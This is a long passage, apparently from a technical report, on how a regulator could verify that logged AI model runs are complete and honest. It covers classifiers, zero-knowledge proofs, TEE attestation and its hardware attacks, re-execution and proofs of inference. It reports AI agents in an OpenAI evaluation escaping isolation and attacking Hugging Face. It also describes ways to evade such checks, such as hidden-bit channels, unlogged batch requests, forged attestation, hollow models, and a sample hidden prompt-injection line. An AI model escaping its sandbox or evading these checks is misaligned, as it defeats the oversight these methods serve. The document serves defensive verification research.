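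A larger number of queries may not be much easier to detect, because the classifier's misses are unlikely to be independent. If they were, the chance of it missing three queries out of three would be about 1 in 8,000. But if an employee finds a wording that gets past the classifier, it will get past a thousand times in a row. The 95% detection rate also comes from a set of test queries, and a lender that wants to hide something will phrase its queries differently.

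The classifier will also flag harmless entries. If it wrongly flags 1% of them and the log contains 20 forbidden queries, it will flag 19 of the forbidden queries and about 10,500 harmless entries. Reading them all at a minute each would take around 175 hours. Raising the threshold would shorten the review but cause the classifier to miss more forbidden queries.

The regulator can check what the classifier misses by reading a random sample of the unflagged entries. If it reads 3,000 and finds no forbidden queries, it can be 95% confident that fewer than one in 1,000 unflagged entries is forbidden. A log of this size could still contain about 1,000 forbidden queries that the classifier missed.

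The tree can at least make the search results hard to tamper with. The company runs the agreed classifier and stores a flag with each entry. It also marks every point in the tree that has a flagged entry below it, and includes the marks in the hashes. When the regulator asks for all flagged entries, the company opens the marked branches and shows that the others carry no mark, so it cannot leave one out without detection. The regulator still has to rerun the classifier on some entries to check that the company set the flags honestly.

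### Searching without reading everyone's text

A regulator that tries to protect applicants' privacy by reading a million applications defeats part of the purpose. The classifier can instead run inside a trusted execution environment that releases only the flagged entries. This is fast, but the regulator has to trust the hardware.

The other solution is a *zero-knowledge proof*, which convinces a verifier that a computation gave a certain result without revealing anything else about it. *Zero-Knowledge Middleboxes* (Grubbs, Arun et al., 2022) applies such proofs to network filters. A school that blocks certain websites cannot enforce the block if its pupils' computers encrypt their requests for web addresses. In the proposed design, each computer sends the encrypted request with a proof that the address inside complies with the school's policy. The proof reveals nothing else about the address,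 and the filter drops any request without a valid proof. In favourable settings, the filter needed 2 to 5 milliseconds to check a proof, but the pupil's computer needed several seconds to create one.

The hosting company could similarly prove, for each log entry, that the hashed text scores below the agreed threshold on the agreed classifier. At five seconds a proof, 2²⁰ entries would take one machine 61 days, although many machines could share the work. The proofs would probably take much longer in practice, because classifying text by its meaning requires far more arithmetic than checking a web address against a filter.

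The privacy also makes the classifier's mistakes harder to find. People who read a sample of unflagged entries may notice what it missed, but zero-knowledge proofs keep those entries hidden. The school's filter has another advantage over the log because it sits on the only route out of the building, so a pupil can't reach a website without sending a proof. With the log, someone can avoid the proof requirement by keeping a query out of it.

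### Two searches of real records

In 2025, Microsoft twice investigated how the Israeli Ministry of Defense was using its cloud service, Azure. In May, after an internal review and one by an outside firm, Microsoft said it had found no evidence so far that its Azure and AI technologies had been used to harm people in Gaza. It acknowledged in the same statement that it cannot see how customers use its software on their own servers, or what the ministry does on other providers' clouds.

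In August, the *Guardian* reported that an Israeli military intelligence unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, and Microsoft opened a second review. In September, its president, Brad Smith, told employees that Microsoft had found evidence supporting parts of the report, including the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft then disabled some of the unit's services. Smith said the reviewers had relied on Microsoft's own business records, such as accounts, internal documents and messages, and had not looked at the customer's content, out of respect for its privacy.

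Those records can show how much storage a customer bought, where it was and which services the customer used, but not whether a stored file is a phone call or what anybody asked a model about it. Microsoft was in much the same position as the lender's hosting company, but had even less information than a log of hashed inputs would provide. The first review found nothing, and the second succeeded at least partly because journalists had told Microsoft where to look.

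The second case, from July 2026, involves a company's own runs, so there was no customer privacy to protect. During a security evaluation at OpenAI, AI agents escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's technical report, published in August, the attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

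METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated independently and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although they were supposed to be isolated from one another. About 700 of the agents had joined the attack. Even with this much evidence, METR was cautious about the agents' purpose, judging that they seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the evaluation scored them.

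OPAQUE cites this incident as a reason to adopt TRACE, arguing that a written policy does not prove which controls were in force. That is fair, but signed records alone would not have shortened the week between the end of the attack and OpenAI's discovery of it. Earlier discovery would have required a person or a classifier to check the messages while the agents were writing them.

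## Attesting which code ran and locking data to it

A log is only as complete and accurate as the software that writes it, and so far the regulator has to trust the hosting company about which software that is. *Remote attestation* lets the regulator check this from a distance. A chip in the machine signs a statement about the software with a key that even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read.

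### How remote attestation works

Suppose the hosting company runs the approved model in a trusted execution environment (TEE), whose memory even the machine's operating system cannot read. The regulator can then check the software in four steps:

1. When the machine starts, code built into the chip hashes the first piece of software before running it. That piece hashes the next one before starting it, and so on. The chip combines the hashes into a hash chain, like the one for log entries, in a register that software can add to but not overwrite. Engineers call the final value the *measurement* and the whole procedure *measured boot*.
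2. The regulator sends the machine a random number that nobody has used before. Without this challenge, the company could resend an old report from a day when the machine was running the approved software.
3. The chip signs a report containing the measurement, the random number and a short field that the running software fills in.
4. The regulator verifies the report. Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, lists three checks: the signature must be valid under the chip maker's certificates, the measurement must match one that the verifier trusts, and the random number must be fresh.

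The certificates form a chain. The chip maker's root key signs a certificate for an intermediate key, which signs one for the key in the individual chip. The regulator needs only the public root key, which it should get directly from the maker.

The measurement is a string of bytes, so to find out what software it stands for, the regulator needs the source code and a build process that always turns the same code into identical files. It can then build the software itself, compute the measurement and check that it matches the reported one. If the company publishes only the measurement and keeps the code secret, the regulator can tell whether the software has changed, but not what it does.

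The measurement taken at startup usually leaves out the model's weights because they are too large to be part of the software image, so the attested software has to hash the weights when it loads them and put that hash in a signed report. The software can also publish a new public key in the report's short field and keep the matching private key inside the TEE. Anyone who has checked the report can then use the public key to encrypt a message that only this software can read.

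The graphics chip lies outside the main processor's TEE and needs a separate report. Some of Nvidia's recent graphics chips, including the H100, can report on their firmware and have their own signing keys. The software in the main processor's TEE challenges the graphics chip, checks its report, and sets up an encrypted channel to it before sending any data. The regulator needs both reports and must know that they belong to the same machine.

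### What a valid report establishes

A valid report shows that somebody loaded this software on this genuine chip, but not what the software does. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on the TEE in AMD's server processors, states that attestation proves which code was loaded, not that the code is correct. If the approved program has a flaw that lets an operator add a sentence to the model's instructions, the measurement will be the same whether or not anyone uses the flaw. Similarly, Bicakci writes that attestation can show that the declared model processed an unaltered application, but not that it made a good decision.

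The report also covers only one machine. A hosting company with a hundred servers can attest one and leave the rest out. The approved server's report will look the same even if an employee is using a separate laptop to guess applicants' ethnicity.

### Attesting a safety test

Two prototypes give an idea of the overhead of attestation. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth et al., 2025) addresses audits in which the company and the auditor don't trust each other. The company wants to show that its model passed a safety test without handing over the weights, and the auditor wants to keep the test questions secret so that nobody can train a model on them.

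Both sides check a newly started TEE's report, then encrypt their material to its public key. The software inside hashes the model and the test, runs the test, and releases a single overall result. A signed statement ties the result to the two hashes and goes into a public log. Later, a user can send a prompt to a TEE that has loaded a model with the same hash. The answer comes with a statement that links the model, its test result, the prompt and the answer. Each user's session starts with empty memory, so nothing remains from earlier prompts.

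The prototype ran Llama-3.1-8B, a model with eight billion weights, on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, a type of TEE without a graphics chip. To fit the model into memory, Schnabl and colleagues compressed it to four bits per weight. They sent it 500 prompts from each of three tests and compared the cost with other ways of running the same model:

| Set-up | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Tokens per second |
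|---|---|---|
| TEE, four processor cores | $5.80 | 1.84 |
| Same number of cores, no TEE | $2.61 | 2.04 |
| Graphics chip, no TEE, uncompressed model | $0.12 | 202 |

Running the model in the TEE cost 2.2 times as much as running it on an ordinary processor and about 48 times as much as running it on a graphics chip. The introduction to *Attestable Audits* gives 21.7 times for the graphics chip comparison, but that is the ratio between the second and third rows, neither of which uses a TEE. Most of the extra cost therefore comes from not using a graphics chip. Schnabl and colleagues expect that a TEE with one could bring the overhead down to about five times, but they did not test this.

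A lender could probably afford even the slow version. If the figures apply to both the text the model reads and the text it writes, a 500-token application with a 100-token answer would cost 3.5 cents and take about five and a half minutes. At 2,900 applications a day, the lender would need eleven such machines, costing about $100 a day in total. The compression is a more serious drawback because it may affect decisions. The compressed model in the TEE answered 51.4% of multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed one, although a difference in how much text each could take in at once may have contributed to the gap.

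### Attesting a filter

*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes how to attest a *guardrail* instead of a model. A guardrail is software that checks what an AI agent receives, writes or does, and blocks anything that breaks a rule. Users of an online agent cannot see whether its developer runs the advertised guardrail.

In this design, an open-source program containing the guardrail starts inside a TEE, and the chip measures it. The developer's agent is loaded afterwards and stays secret, but all its inputs and outputs must pass through the measured program. For every answer, the program requests a signed report containing a hash of the user's message and the answer. A user can compute the expected measurement from the open-source code and check the report offline.

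The verification detected every simulated attack: ten changes to the guardrail's code, a hundred to the report and a hundred to the answer. This confirms that the implementation checks what it should, but none of the attacks targeted the hardware. Answers took 34% longer on average than without a TEE. Creating a report took about a tenth of a second, and checking one took five milliseconds. The machine cost only 19 cents an hour, though this was 18.5 times as much as a small ordinary server, mainly because the TEE has to hold the entire system in memory.

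Jin and colleagues are clear about what users should not conclude from a valid proof:

- The guardrail can make mistakes. One that they tested, Llama Guard 3, caught only 54% of unsafe content, and 41% of what it flagged was safe.
- A malicious developer can study the open-source guardrail and find ways around it.
- The measured program may have a flaw that lets the agent bypass the guardrail, since the chip does not measure the agent. They suggest accepting only agents that consist of text instructions and contain no code to run.

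They conclude that nobody should advertise proof of a guardrail as proof of safety. Likewise, a TRACE record that names a filter is not proof of safety.

The prototype's language model, GPT-5.1, ran outside the TEE, on a service that the measured program called over the internet. This also makes it harder to prove that a prohibited computation did not happen. Jin and colleagues leave the verifier to decide whether to trust such services. If the lender used this arrangement, it would send every loan application out of the TEE to another company in readable form.

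### Getting a negative claim from encryption

Attestation is much more useful for negative claims when it controls access to data. Suppose the lender's applications exist only in encrypted form, and a *key broker*, a service the regulator trusts, gives the decryption key only to software with an approved measurement. Suppose also that the approved software cannot ask a model for an applicant's ethnicity and never releases the key or the text of an application. Then nobody has used these applications to ask any model for an applicant's ethnicity.

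This conclusion covers every machine, including ones the regulator doesn't know about, because an application is unreadable without the key. The regulator can therefore concentrate on one program and one key instead of searching for unknown machines.

Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in 2024, uses this idea for AI requests that are too demanding for a phone. The phone encrypts each request so that only servers running publicly listed software can read it. Apple designed that software to delete the request after answering it and to prevent Apple's staff from seeing it. Schnabl and colleagues compare it with their own system because outsiders can inspect the exact software in both. If everything works as designed, Apple can claim that its staff did not read a request or train a model on it, without having anyone inspect all of its computers.

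A company can lock weights in the same way. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* describes the Weight Custody Manifest, which OPAQUE released as a developer preview in September 2026 for AI companies whose customers want to run a model on their own machines. Before decrypting the weights, the customer's software requests a single-use challenge from a key broker. The main processor and, where required, the graphics chip sign reports that include the challenge, the software's measurement and a key for the reply. The broker checks that the signatures and certificates are valid and unrevoked and that the reports are fresh. It sends the decryption key only if these checks pass, in a form that only the attested software can open.

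This could also solve the completeness problem for a single model. Nobody can run a model without its weights, so if only software that logs every run can decrypt them, every run of that model is in the log. The lender can't use this for Gemma, because Google has published the weights. It also wouldn't stop an employee from asking a different model the question, so the lender has to lock the applications to keep the query promise.

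OPAQUE says it has run the full exchange on an Nvidia H100 and on AMD and Intel servers in two companies' clouds. Its public test suite of 91 checks is weaker evidence because it uses made-up certificates and skips the cryptographic check of the graphics chip. According to Help Net Security, passing the suite confirms that the code's logic works, but users have to test the hardware separately.

### Where the lock fails

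The argument fails if anyone has a readable copy of the data made before it was encrypted. Many such copies typically exist of a lender's data, in emails, backups, scanned payslips and the systems of brokers who forwarded the application. Encrypting last year's applications today doesn't prove anything about what happened to them last year. The regulator would need evidence that no readable copies survive, which is another negative claim and no easier to prove than the original.

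The approved software may also allow the prohibited computation. If it passes whatever the lender's staff ask to a language model, an employee can ask about ethnicity inside the TEE, and every report will still be valid. To prevent this, the measurement has to cover the standing instructions and the form of the question, and staff must not be able to change either. The agent in Proof-of-Guardrail would not meet this requirement, because the developer loads it after the measurement.

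The software's output should also be limited. If it returns an explanation in free text, the explanation may include the applicant's name, which anyone could paste into another model. If it can only return "approve" or one of 15 fixed reasons for refusal, there are 16 possible outputs, so each run reveals at most four bits. That is too little for most names, but two bits are enough to indicate one of four ethnic groups. The regulator therefore still has to read the code to check that the reasons mean what they appear to mean. It should also limit how often the lender can submit the same application, because each further run could reveal a little more.

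Even strict software does not settle the inference promise, because the model still reads the applicant's name.

The lock also fails if someone extracts a signing key from a chip. Help Net Security points out that a valid signature looks the same whether it comes from the chip or an attacker with its key. With that key, the hosting company could sign a false report, get the decryption key from the broker, and use an ordinary computer to read every application. The Weight Custody Manifest allows a model's owner to withdraw access, but this does not help once someone has copied the decrypted data.

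### Applying the lock to loan applications

Bicakci's scheme for grant applications is close to what the lender needs. A public agency uses a language model to help score applications, and must convince applicants, without publishing the model or criteria, that it used the ones it declared. For each application, a TEE signs a record containing a hash of the original file, a hash of the cleaned-up text, the measurement of the model and criteria, the time and the result. An applicant who appeals can ask an independent auditor to check the record.

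The agency keeps two hashes because it cleans each file before the model reads it. An applicant might hide an instruction such as "assign the maximum score" in white text or in the file's metadata, so the cleaning step checks for hidden instructions and records any it finds. A lender that accepts payslips as PDFs has the same problem.

However, Bicakci's design cleans each proposal outside the TEE, so readable copies exist on ordinary machines. This matters little for his purpose, which is to prove what the approved system did with a proposal. The lender wants to prove that no system ran a prohibited computation on an application, so it would have to move the cleaning inside the TEE and have the applicant's device encrypt the application before sending it.

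A web browser may not be safe enough for this, because it gets its encryption code from the lender's website each time. The lender could send a few applicants a version that also makes a readable copy of their data. An app that the regulator has inspected and that every applicant downloads in the same form would be harder to tamper with.

The lender also needs to know who its borrowers are so it can check their identity, watch for fraud and write to them. It could do the identity check in a second attested program and release names to its staff only once the assessment is final. The query promise would then be that nobody used the application to ask a model about the applicant's ethnicity before the decision. This is weaker than the original promise because an employee could still ask afterwards, but it protects the decision itself, which matters most to the applicant.

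Names are also available outside the encrypted data. An employee who knows that a certain person has applied can type the name into any model without decrypting anything. Encryption can only support a claim about a particular set of data, so the promise should be worded to cover only that data.

### Attacks on the hardware

TEEs protect a customer who rents a machine from a cloud company but does not trust the company's software or administrators. The primer *AMD SEV-SNP* explains that AMD's security model still relies on whoever hosts the running machine not to attack it physically. That host is usually the cloud company itself.

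A cloud customer may accept this assumption, because a large cloud company has little reason to break into its own servers. It is much harder for the lender's regulator to accept, because the hosting company is part of the prover and the machines are in the hosting company's building.

In October 2025, researchers from Purdue University and Georgia Tech disclosed TEE.fail, an attack that requires physical access to the server but, according to SC Media, only cheap off-the-shelf electronics. The researchers extracted secret keys from Intel's and AMD's TEEs, including AMD TEEs that have a recently added protection. Intel (2025) lists its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors and its Xeon 6 processors as affected. Two earlier attacks, Wiretap and Battering RAM, had worked on third-generation Xeons, which use an older type of memory.

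SecurityWeek reports that an attacker can also use the extracted keys to compromise Nvidia's system for attesting its graphics chips, and then run AI models without any TEE protection. The regulator relies on the main processor's TEE to check the graphics chip, so a false report from the processor undermines the attestation of both chips.

The researchers also forged an Intel report with nonsensical measurements that still passed verification at Intel's highest level of trust, according to a forum post, *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*. A verifier that compares measurements would have rejected this report, but someone who can forge it can also forge one with the approved measurement.

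Intel responded to the research by saying that physical attacks of this kind remain outside the scope of its protections. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* says that AMD took the same view and planned no firmware update. According to the AMD primer, the attacks confirm the decision to exclude physical attacks. That exclusion is reasonable for AMD's usual customers, but it means that neither company promises the protection the lender's regulator needs most.

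*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports a software-only attack on AMD's EPYC Milan server processors that requires no physical access. The attack extracts the secret seed from which the chip derives its signing keys. AMD's design gives each firmware version a different key so that a machine with old, vulnerable firmware cannot pass as an updated one. An attacker who has the seed can bypass this protection, so a Milan processor's report that it is running the latest firmware may be false.

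### What a verifier should now assume

If the prover has had sole access to the machine, a valid report shows either that the approved software ran or that the prover has extracted a key. The regulator can make key extraction less likely, but can no longer ignore the possibility.

The verifier could start by refusing reports from processors with known software attacks, such as Milan. It could also accept reports only from a list of specific chips, so that forging a report would require a key extracted from one of those chips rather than from any genuine chip of the same model anywhere in the world.

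The listed chips then need physical protection. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, argues that the hardware should show signs of tampering, as in nuclear inspections, but need not be impossible to break into. Seals, cameras and surprise visits would deter a prover that fears exposure, but they have to be in place before the hosting company receives the chips. If the company extracts a key in May, a seal that the regulator attaches in June will stay intact while the company uses the key to forge reports on another machine.

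Some researchers propose supplementing the chip's attestation with an endorsement from an organisation. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) aims to give assurance that a TEE is running in a data centre, and *TEE Anchor* (2026) proposes endorsements by organisations as a defence against physical attacks. Such an endorsement is useful to the regulator only if the endorser is independent of the prover. The hosting company cannot endorse itself, so the lender may have to put its machines in another company's building.

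Using TEEs from several makers strengthens some claims but weakens others. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same test on different makers' hardware, so that each reader can choose which attestation to believe. They add that this makes secrets less safe, because a single broken TEE can reveal them. The lender's negative claim depends on keeping the applications secret, so giving the key to both Intel and AMD machines would weaken that claim. The broker could instead split the key so that an attacker has to break both TEEs, but then the approved software would have to work across two machines.

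### Who offers attested model runs

In his classification of ways to govern models in use, Ansari rates attested runs as "near-term", meaning that the technology exists but will take roughly two to three years to integrate or scale up. He puts per-output certificates, which tie each output to its input, model and TEE, five to ten years away.

Ansari's survey of providers' documentation, dated 22 May 2026, found that Google and Amazon both rent out TEEs, but that neither offered attested runs through its service for accessing ready-made models. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI documented attested runs at all. Ansari attributes this to the providers' product decisions rather than to missing technology.

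The survey left out Microsoft's Azure because its offering largely overlaps with OpenAI's. That omission matters here because Bicakci describes an Azure service that runs a language model in an Intel TEE. Microsoft publishes a policy listing the models, software and standing instructions approved for the service, and customers can check the policy against the attestation. Bicakci also mentions Anthropic's technical design for running models confidentially. This does not contradict the survey, because publishing a design is different from offering a service.

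The lender does not have to wait for any of these companies. Gemma's 24 gigabytes of weights fit on a single H100, so the hosting company could rent or buy a server with a TEE and run the model on it. The regulator would still need someone to read the approved software and check each new version, because every update changes the measurement.

Ansari also rated each of his twenty mechanisms against different adversaries. Against a state that runs its own models, seventeen are inadequate and three are partial (attested runs, signed tool calls and limits on usage). He marked down attestation because a state could compromise the chip maker's keys or the attestation service, and because providers do not yet offer attested runs to their customers.

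Assuming providers will offer attestation, he rates it as adequate against a deployer of medium capability, which might describe a hosting company. Oddly, he does not give it that rating against a deployer of low capability, so the ratings should be treated as rough. "Adequate" also seems too generous for a company that keeps the machines in its own building, because TEE.fail required neither a state's resources nor the chip maker's keys.

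## Checking that logged runs were what they claimed

A signed report from a chip is trustworthy only if nobody has extracted the chip's key. The regulator can also test the log entries themselves. It can use *re-execution*, running the approved model again on a logged input and comparing the result with the logged output, or it can demand a mathematical proof that the output is correct. Both methods take more computation than attestation, but neither has to depend on a secret inside the hosting company's machines.

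Both methods test whether *f*(*x*) = *y*, where *f* is the model, *x* the input and *y* the output. They can't reveal that the company replaced one run with another in the log. If an employee asks for an applicant's ethnicity, the company can log a harmless question with the model's genuine answer, and the entry will pass. The regulator therefore needs an outside record of what went in and came out. This could be an applicant's receipt, or hashes from a device on the data centre's network cables. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes such a device. Re-execution then shows whether the approved model, with its declared instructions, produces that output from that input. If the company had secretly told the model to signal ethnicity by choosing between "declined" and "refused", re-execution without that instruction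 would produce a different word from the recorded one for some applicants.

### Why honest repeats differ

Chips store numbers with a limited number of digits and round as they add, so the order of addition can change the result. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in a 16-bit format whose largest value is 65,504. In this format, (65,504 − 65,504) + 1 is 1, but 65,504 + (−65,504 + 1) is 0, because the format cannot represent −65,503 and rounds it to −65,504.

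A chip may add up thousands of products to compute one activation, and how it groups them depends on its design, the software and the number of requests in the batch. Badash and colleagues multiplied the same two short lists of numbers on two Nvidia chips and got 0.0020 on an A100 but 0 on an L40S.

Such differences are usually too small to matter. But if the two highest-scoring tokens are almost tied, a rounding error can change which one is chosen, and the rest of the answer then continues from a different token. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which a large Qwen model, with random sampling turned off, gave 80 different answers when the same prompt was run 1,000 times.

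### Accepting small differences

DiFR allows for rounding differences by comparing the two runs one token at a time. The verifier gives the model the logged prompt and answer together and checks which token the model would have chosen at each position, given the logged text before it. One different token therefore does not affect the rest of the comparison. The check is also quick, because models process existing text three to five times faster than they generate it.

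The verifier needs the sampling seed. In the method that DiFR covers, the software gives each possible token a score ℓ, adds a random number *g* multiplied by a "temperature" *T*, and picks the token with the highest total. The seed fixes the random numbers, so the verifier can compute the same totals. If the log contains token *t* and the verifier would have picked *v*, the difference at that position is

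δ = (ℓ[*v*] + *T* · *g*[*v*]) − (ℓ[*t*] + *T* · *g*[*t*]).

The verifier reruns the computation with the claimed model and seed, then measures how far each logged token scores below the token the rerun picks. This difference is zero if the tokens match and small if rounding tipped a near-tie. A wrong model or seed produces larger differences. The verifier caps extreme values, averages over many tokens and compares the average with that of runs it knows were reported correctly.

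Karvonen and colleagues tested DiFR on three models with 8 to 30 billion weights, using about a million output tokens for each set-up. In honest runs, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. They then introduced faults, including *quantisation*, which means storing numbers with fewer bits to save memory and time. DiFR could distinguish a model quantised to four bits from the original almost perfectly within 300 tokens. Subtler changes, such as quantising only the model's working memory of earlier tokens to eight bits, took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect.

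Mixed hardware made the method less sensitive. When the honest runs of the 30-billion-weight model came from several kinds of chip, the standard score could not reliably detect a sampling temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0. Either matching the verifier's hardware and software to the provider's or giving more weight to rare large differences solved this.

If the provider also records a compressed copy of some activations, the verifier can detect four-bit quantisation from two tokens. However, this version checks only that the activations match the text, so a provider could write any answer, run the model over it and record valid activations.

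### What the tolerance leaves room for

The lender's assessments are about 100 tokens long, so DiFR can detect subtle faults only across a group of them. An entry with the wrong input could probably be detected from far fewer tokens, because many of them would not match.

The larger problem is that a dishonest company can hide information within the tolerance. Suppose that at two positions in every hundred, rounding could have produced either of two tokens. The company can deliberately choose which token appears, and each choice carries one bit of information. A 100-token assessment could then carry two hidden bits, enough to record which of four ethnic groups the applicant belongs to. Cankaya notes that statistical checks can limit the capacity of such hidden channels but cannot eliminate them.

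A company can also use the tolerance to hide extra work. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that a verifier could set the tolerance by storing the working memory at eight bits and treating the resulting differences as harmless. A company could then store its own working memory at eight bits without being noticed, which would halve the memory's size and leave space on the chip for unlogged requests.

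### Repeating a run exactly

Cankaya found that the verifier may not need a tolerance. He ran two widely used programs for serving models, vLLM and Hugging Face Transformers, unmodified and without their reproducibility settings. Repeated runs, typically on prompts of 10,000 tokens, gave bit-for-bit identical results when he kept the chip model, software versions, quantisation, division of the model among chips and batch size the same. Two A100 chips rented from different companies also gave identical results.

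Some models with weights quantised to integers were the exception. Cankaya traced this to *atomic additions*, in which many parts of the chip add to the same stored number in whatever order they finish, which changes from run to run. Only certain *kernels*, the small programs that carry out individual operations on the chip, used atomic additions. One quantised version of the model Qwen3 8B gave varying results with such a kernel and identical results with another. The regulator can require kernels like the second one.

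Tsyrulnikov doubted that chips in production could do this, but Cankaya's experiments suggest that Nvidia chips, at least, can if the log contains the right information. Logging the batch size adds one whole number per forward pass. A large provider that moves requests between different chips would have to record more, but the lender can specify its chip and software in its agreement with the regulator.

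Repeating a run exactly also helps reveal hidden requests in a batch. In Cankaya's tests, adding requests to a batch generally changed the rounding for the first one, but the content of the added requests made no difference. If the log lists eight requests and the recorded numbers match only a batch of nine, the regulator knows that a request is missing but can't tell what it contained.

This check can miss hidden requests. When the model was reading inputs longer than about 4,000 tokens, batch size no longer affected the results. When it was writing, some neighbouring batch sizes, such as four and five, gave the same numbers. A company that knows this could hide a fifth request in a batch of four. It could also run the hidden request separately, which would not affect the rounding of the logged ones.

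Some developers use *batch-invariant* kernels, which give the same result at any batch size. Cankaya cites a throughput loss of about 20% for kernels from Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reports minimal overhead for the kernels it built for its V4 models. Batch-invariant kernels make it simpler to repeat a run, but they also remove the evidence an extra request would leave in the results. Ordinary kernels may therefore be better for the lender, and Cankaya suggests that rules could require kernels whose results depend on whatever the verifier wants to check.

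*EigenAI* (Alves, Stephens and colleagues, 2026) describes a commercial service that uses the batch-invariant approach. The customer's request fixes the software, type of chip and seed, and the operator publishes an encrypted record of the run. If somebody challenges the record, other operators repeat the run inside TEEs and compare the output byte by byte. An operator whose output doesn't match loses a deposit. Such a system would keep the lender's applications private, but this again requires trusting TEEs.

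### Reproducing a chip's rounding on another machine

A regulator that wants to repeat runs exactly does not have to buy the same chips as the hosting company. Badash and colleagues worked out how Nvidia's matrix units round by giving them chosen numbers. For instance, they added large values that cancel out and checked which small values survived. On the A100's generation, the unit adds eight products to the running total and then another eight, while on the next generation it adds all sixteen at once.

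They wrote software that follows these rules on an ordinary processor. Its results matched the chips' results in all 100,000 randomly generated matrix multiplications. They have not yet built it into a complete model.

Cankaya's emulator reproduced a complete forward pass of the model Qwen3-4B. In one test of the model's attention blocks, which combine information from different tokens, he compared 71 million intermediate numbers with those from a chip and found no differences. For some functions, he had to record the chip's output for every possible 32-bit input, which produced a 4-gigabyte table. The emulator covers only Nvidia chips and does not yet cover *mixture-of-experts* models, which use only part of their weights for each token and include most of the leading models.

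### Proving a run without repeating it

Re-execution requires the model's weights, and usually the text of the application. A zero-knowledge proof can keep both secret. For the lender, the statement to prove would be:

*There are weights W that match the published commitment, and an input x that matches the hash in the log, such that running the declared architecture with W on x gives the output y.*

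A *commitment* is a value, such as a hash, that fixes the weights without revealing them. The architecture is the arrangement of the layers that use those weights.

Checking a computation can be much cheaper than doing it. Suppose a company claims that two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices *A* and *B* have the product *C*. Computing the product in the usual way takes about 69 billion multiplications. The verifier can instead pick a random vector *r* and check whether

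*A*(*Br*) = *Cr*,

which takes about 50 million. If *C* is wrong, a random *r* almost always reveals it. Proof systems for language models apply related random tests to each layer. The verifier works with commitments instead of the matrices themselves, so it doesn't need to hold the weights.

These systems mostly use integers, whereas the chips that serve models use floating-point numbers. *FlashProve-Next* points out that the integer version is not the model that ran. On long texts or near-ties, the two may give different answers, and an honest provider then can't produce a proof. The lender could avoid this by having the regulator approve the integer version and making its decisions with that version.

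*FlashProve-Next* checks random parts of the original floating-point run, with a rounding allowance for each operation. At its default setting, a provider could replace just under half of the tokens in every answer and still pass. Lowering that share to 10% takes about 6.6 times as much proving work. A 10% limit may be enough against providers that want to cut costs, but a lender that wants to hide two bits in an answer needs to change far fewer tokens.

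### What proofs cost

Early proofs of large models were very slow. Karvonen and colleagues cite figures of 803 seconds to prove one forward pass of a 13-billion-weight model with a system called zkLLM, plus 986 seconds to prepare the commitment. *Sable* (2026) compares newer systems by their time per weight and token, in picoseconds (trillionths of a second). The last column applies each rate to Gemma's 12 billion weights and the lender's 600 tokens per application:

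| System | Picoseconds per weight and token | Time per application |
|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 30.2 | 3.6 minutes |
| Sable | 0.48–0.75 | 3.5–5.4 seconds |
| FlashProve | 0.56 | 4.0 seconds |

The application times are rough estimates, because the rates come from other models and partly from faster hardware. FlashProve hides its inputs and weights, but Sable does not yet. At FlashProve's rate, one machine could prove the lender's 2,900 daily assessments in just over three hours.

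Proving every run is still impractical for a large provider. *FlashProve-Next* cites FlashProve's proving time as 71 to 93 times as long as the model takes just to read the same text. At that rate, a company with 10,000 busy chips would need about 700,000 more to prove what they did. Ansari found that none of the four providers he surveyed offered such proofs, and concludes that using them with the largest models still requires research. They may still be practical for a lender that runs one medium-sized model a few thousand times a day.

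Another way to save time is to prove only some of the layers. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) does this for models with up to 70 billion weights, but its prototype does not keep anything secret. It also uses test parameters, and whoever generated them might be able to forge proofs. A real system would need parameters generated in a way that all sides trust.

### Following a few paths through the model

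A scheme from March 2026 reduces the proving time from minutes to milliseconds by giving up some certainty. In Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, the prover puts every activation from a run into a Merkle tree and sends the verifier the root. The verifier then follows a random path backwards:

1. It picks one number in the output and asks for it, along with all the activations in the previous layer that feed into it.
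2. It uses the approved weights to check that these activations produce that number.
3. It picks one of those activations at random and repeats the check one layer further back, until it reaches the input.

Checking activations picked at random from the whole model works less well. Anchuri and colleagues found that two models' activations typically differ only in the later layers, so a check in an early layer often passes even when the output is wrong.

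In experiments with an image classifier and Llama-2-7B, the scheme always distinguished models that behaved very differently, and several attempts to forge convincing activations failed. But the scheme's formal guarantee covers only a prover who uses a model that behaves substantially differently from the approved one. A copy of the approved model with a slight change in how it handles certain surnames might pass. The scheme also reveals activations and weights, so it suits public models like Gemma better than secret ones.

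### The hollow model

A correct proof can still mislead about what ran. *Hollow-LLM Attack* (Gong, Liu and Li, 2026) shows how a provider can run a small model and truthfully prove that a much larger one produced the answer.

In many language models, each layer adds its result to its input. If all the weights in a layer are zero, it passes its input on unchanged. A provider can therefore take a 48-layer model, add another 48 layers of zeros and commit to the result as a 96-layer model. To answer a customer, the provider runs only the original 48. When an auditor asks for a proof, the provider fills in the missing steps, and the equations for all 96 layers hold. In a second version of the attack, the provider widens the model by copying the same numbers several times, with weights that keep the copies from mixing.

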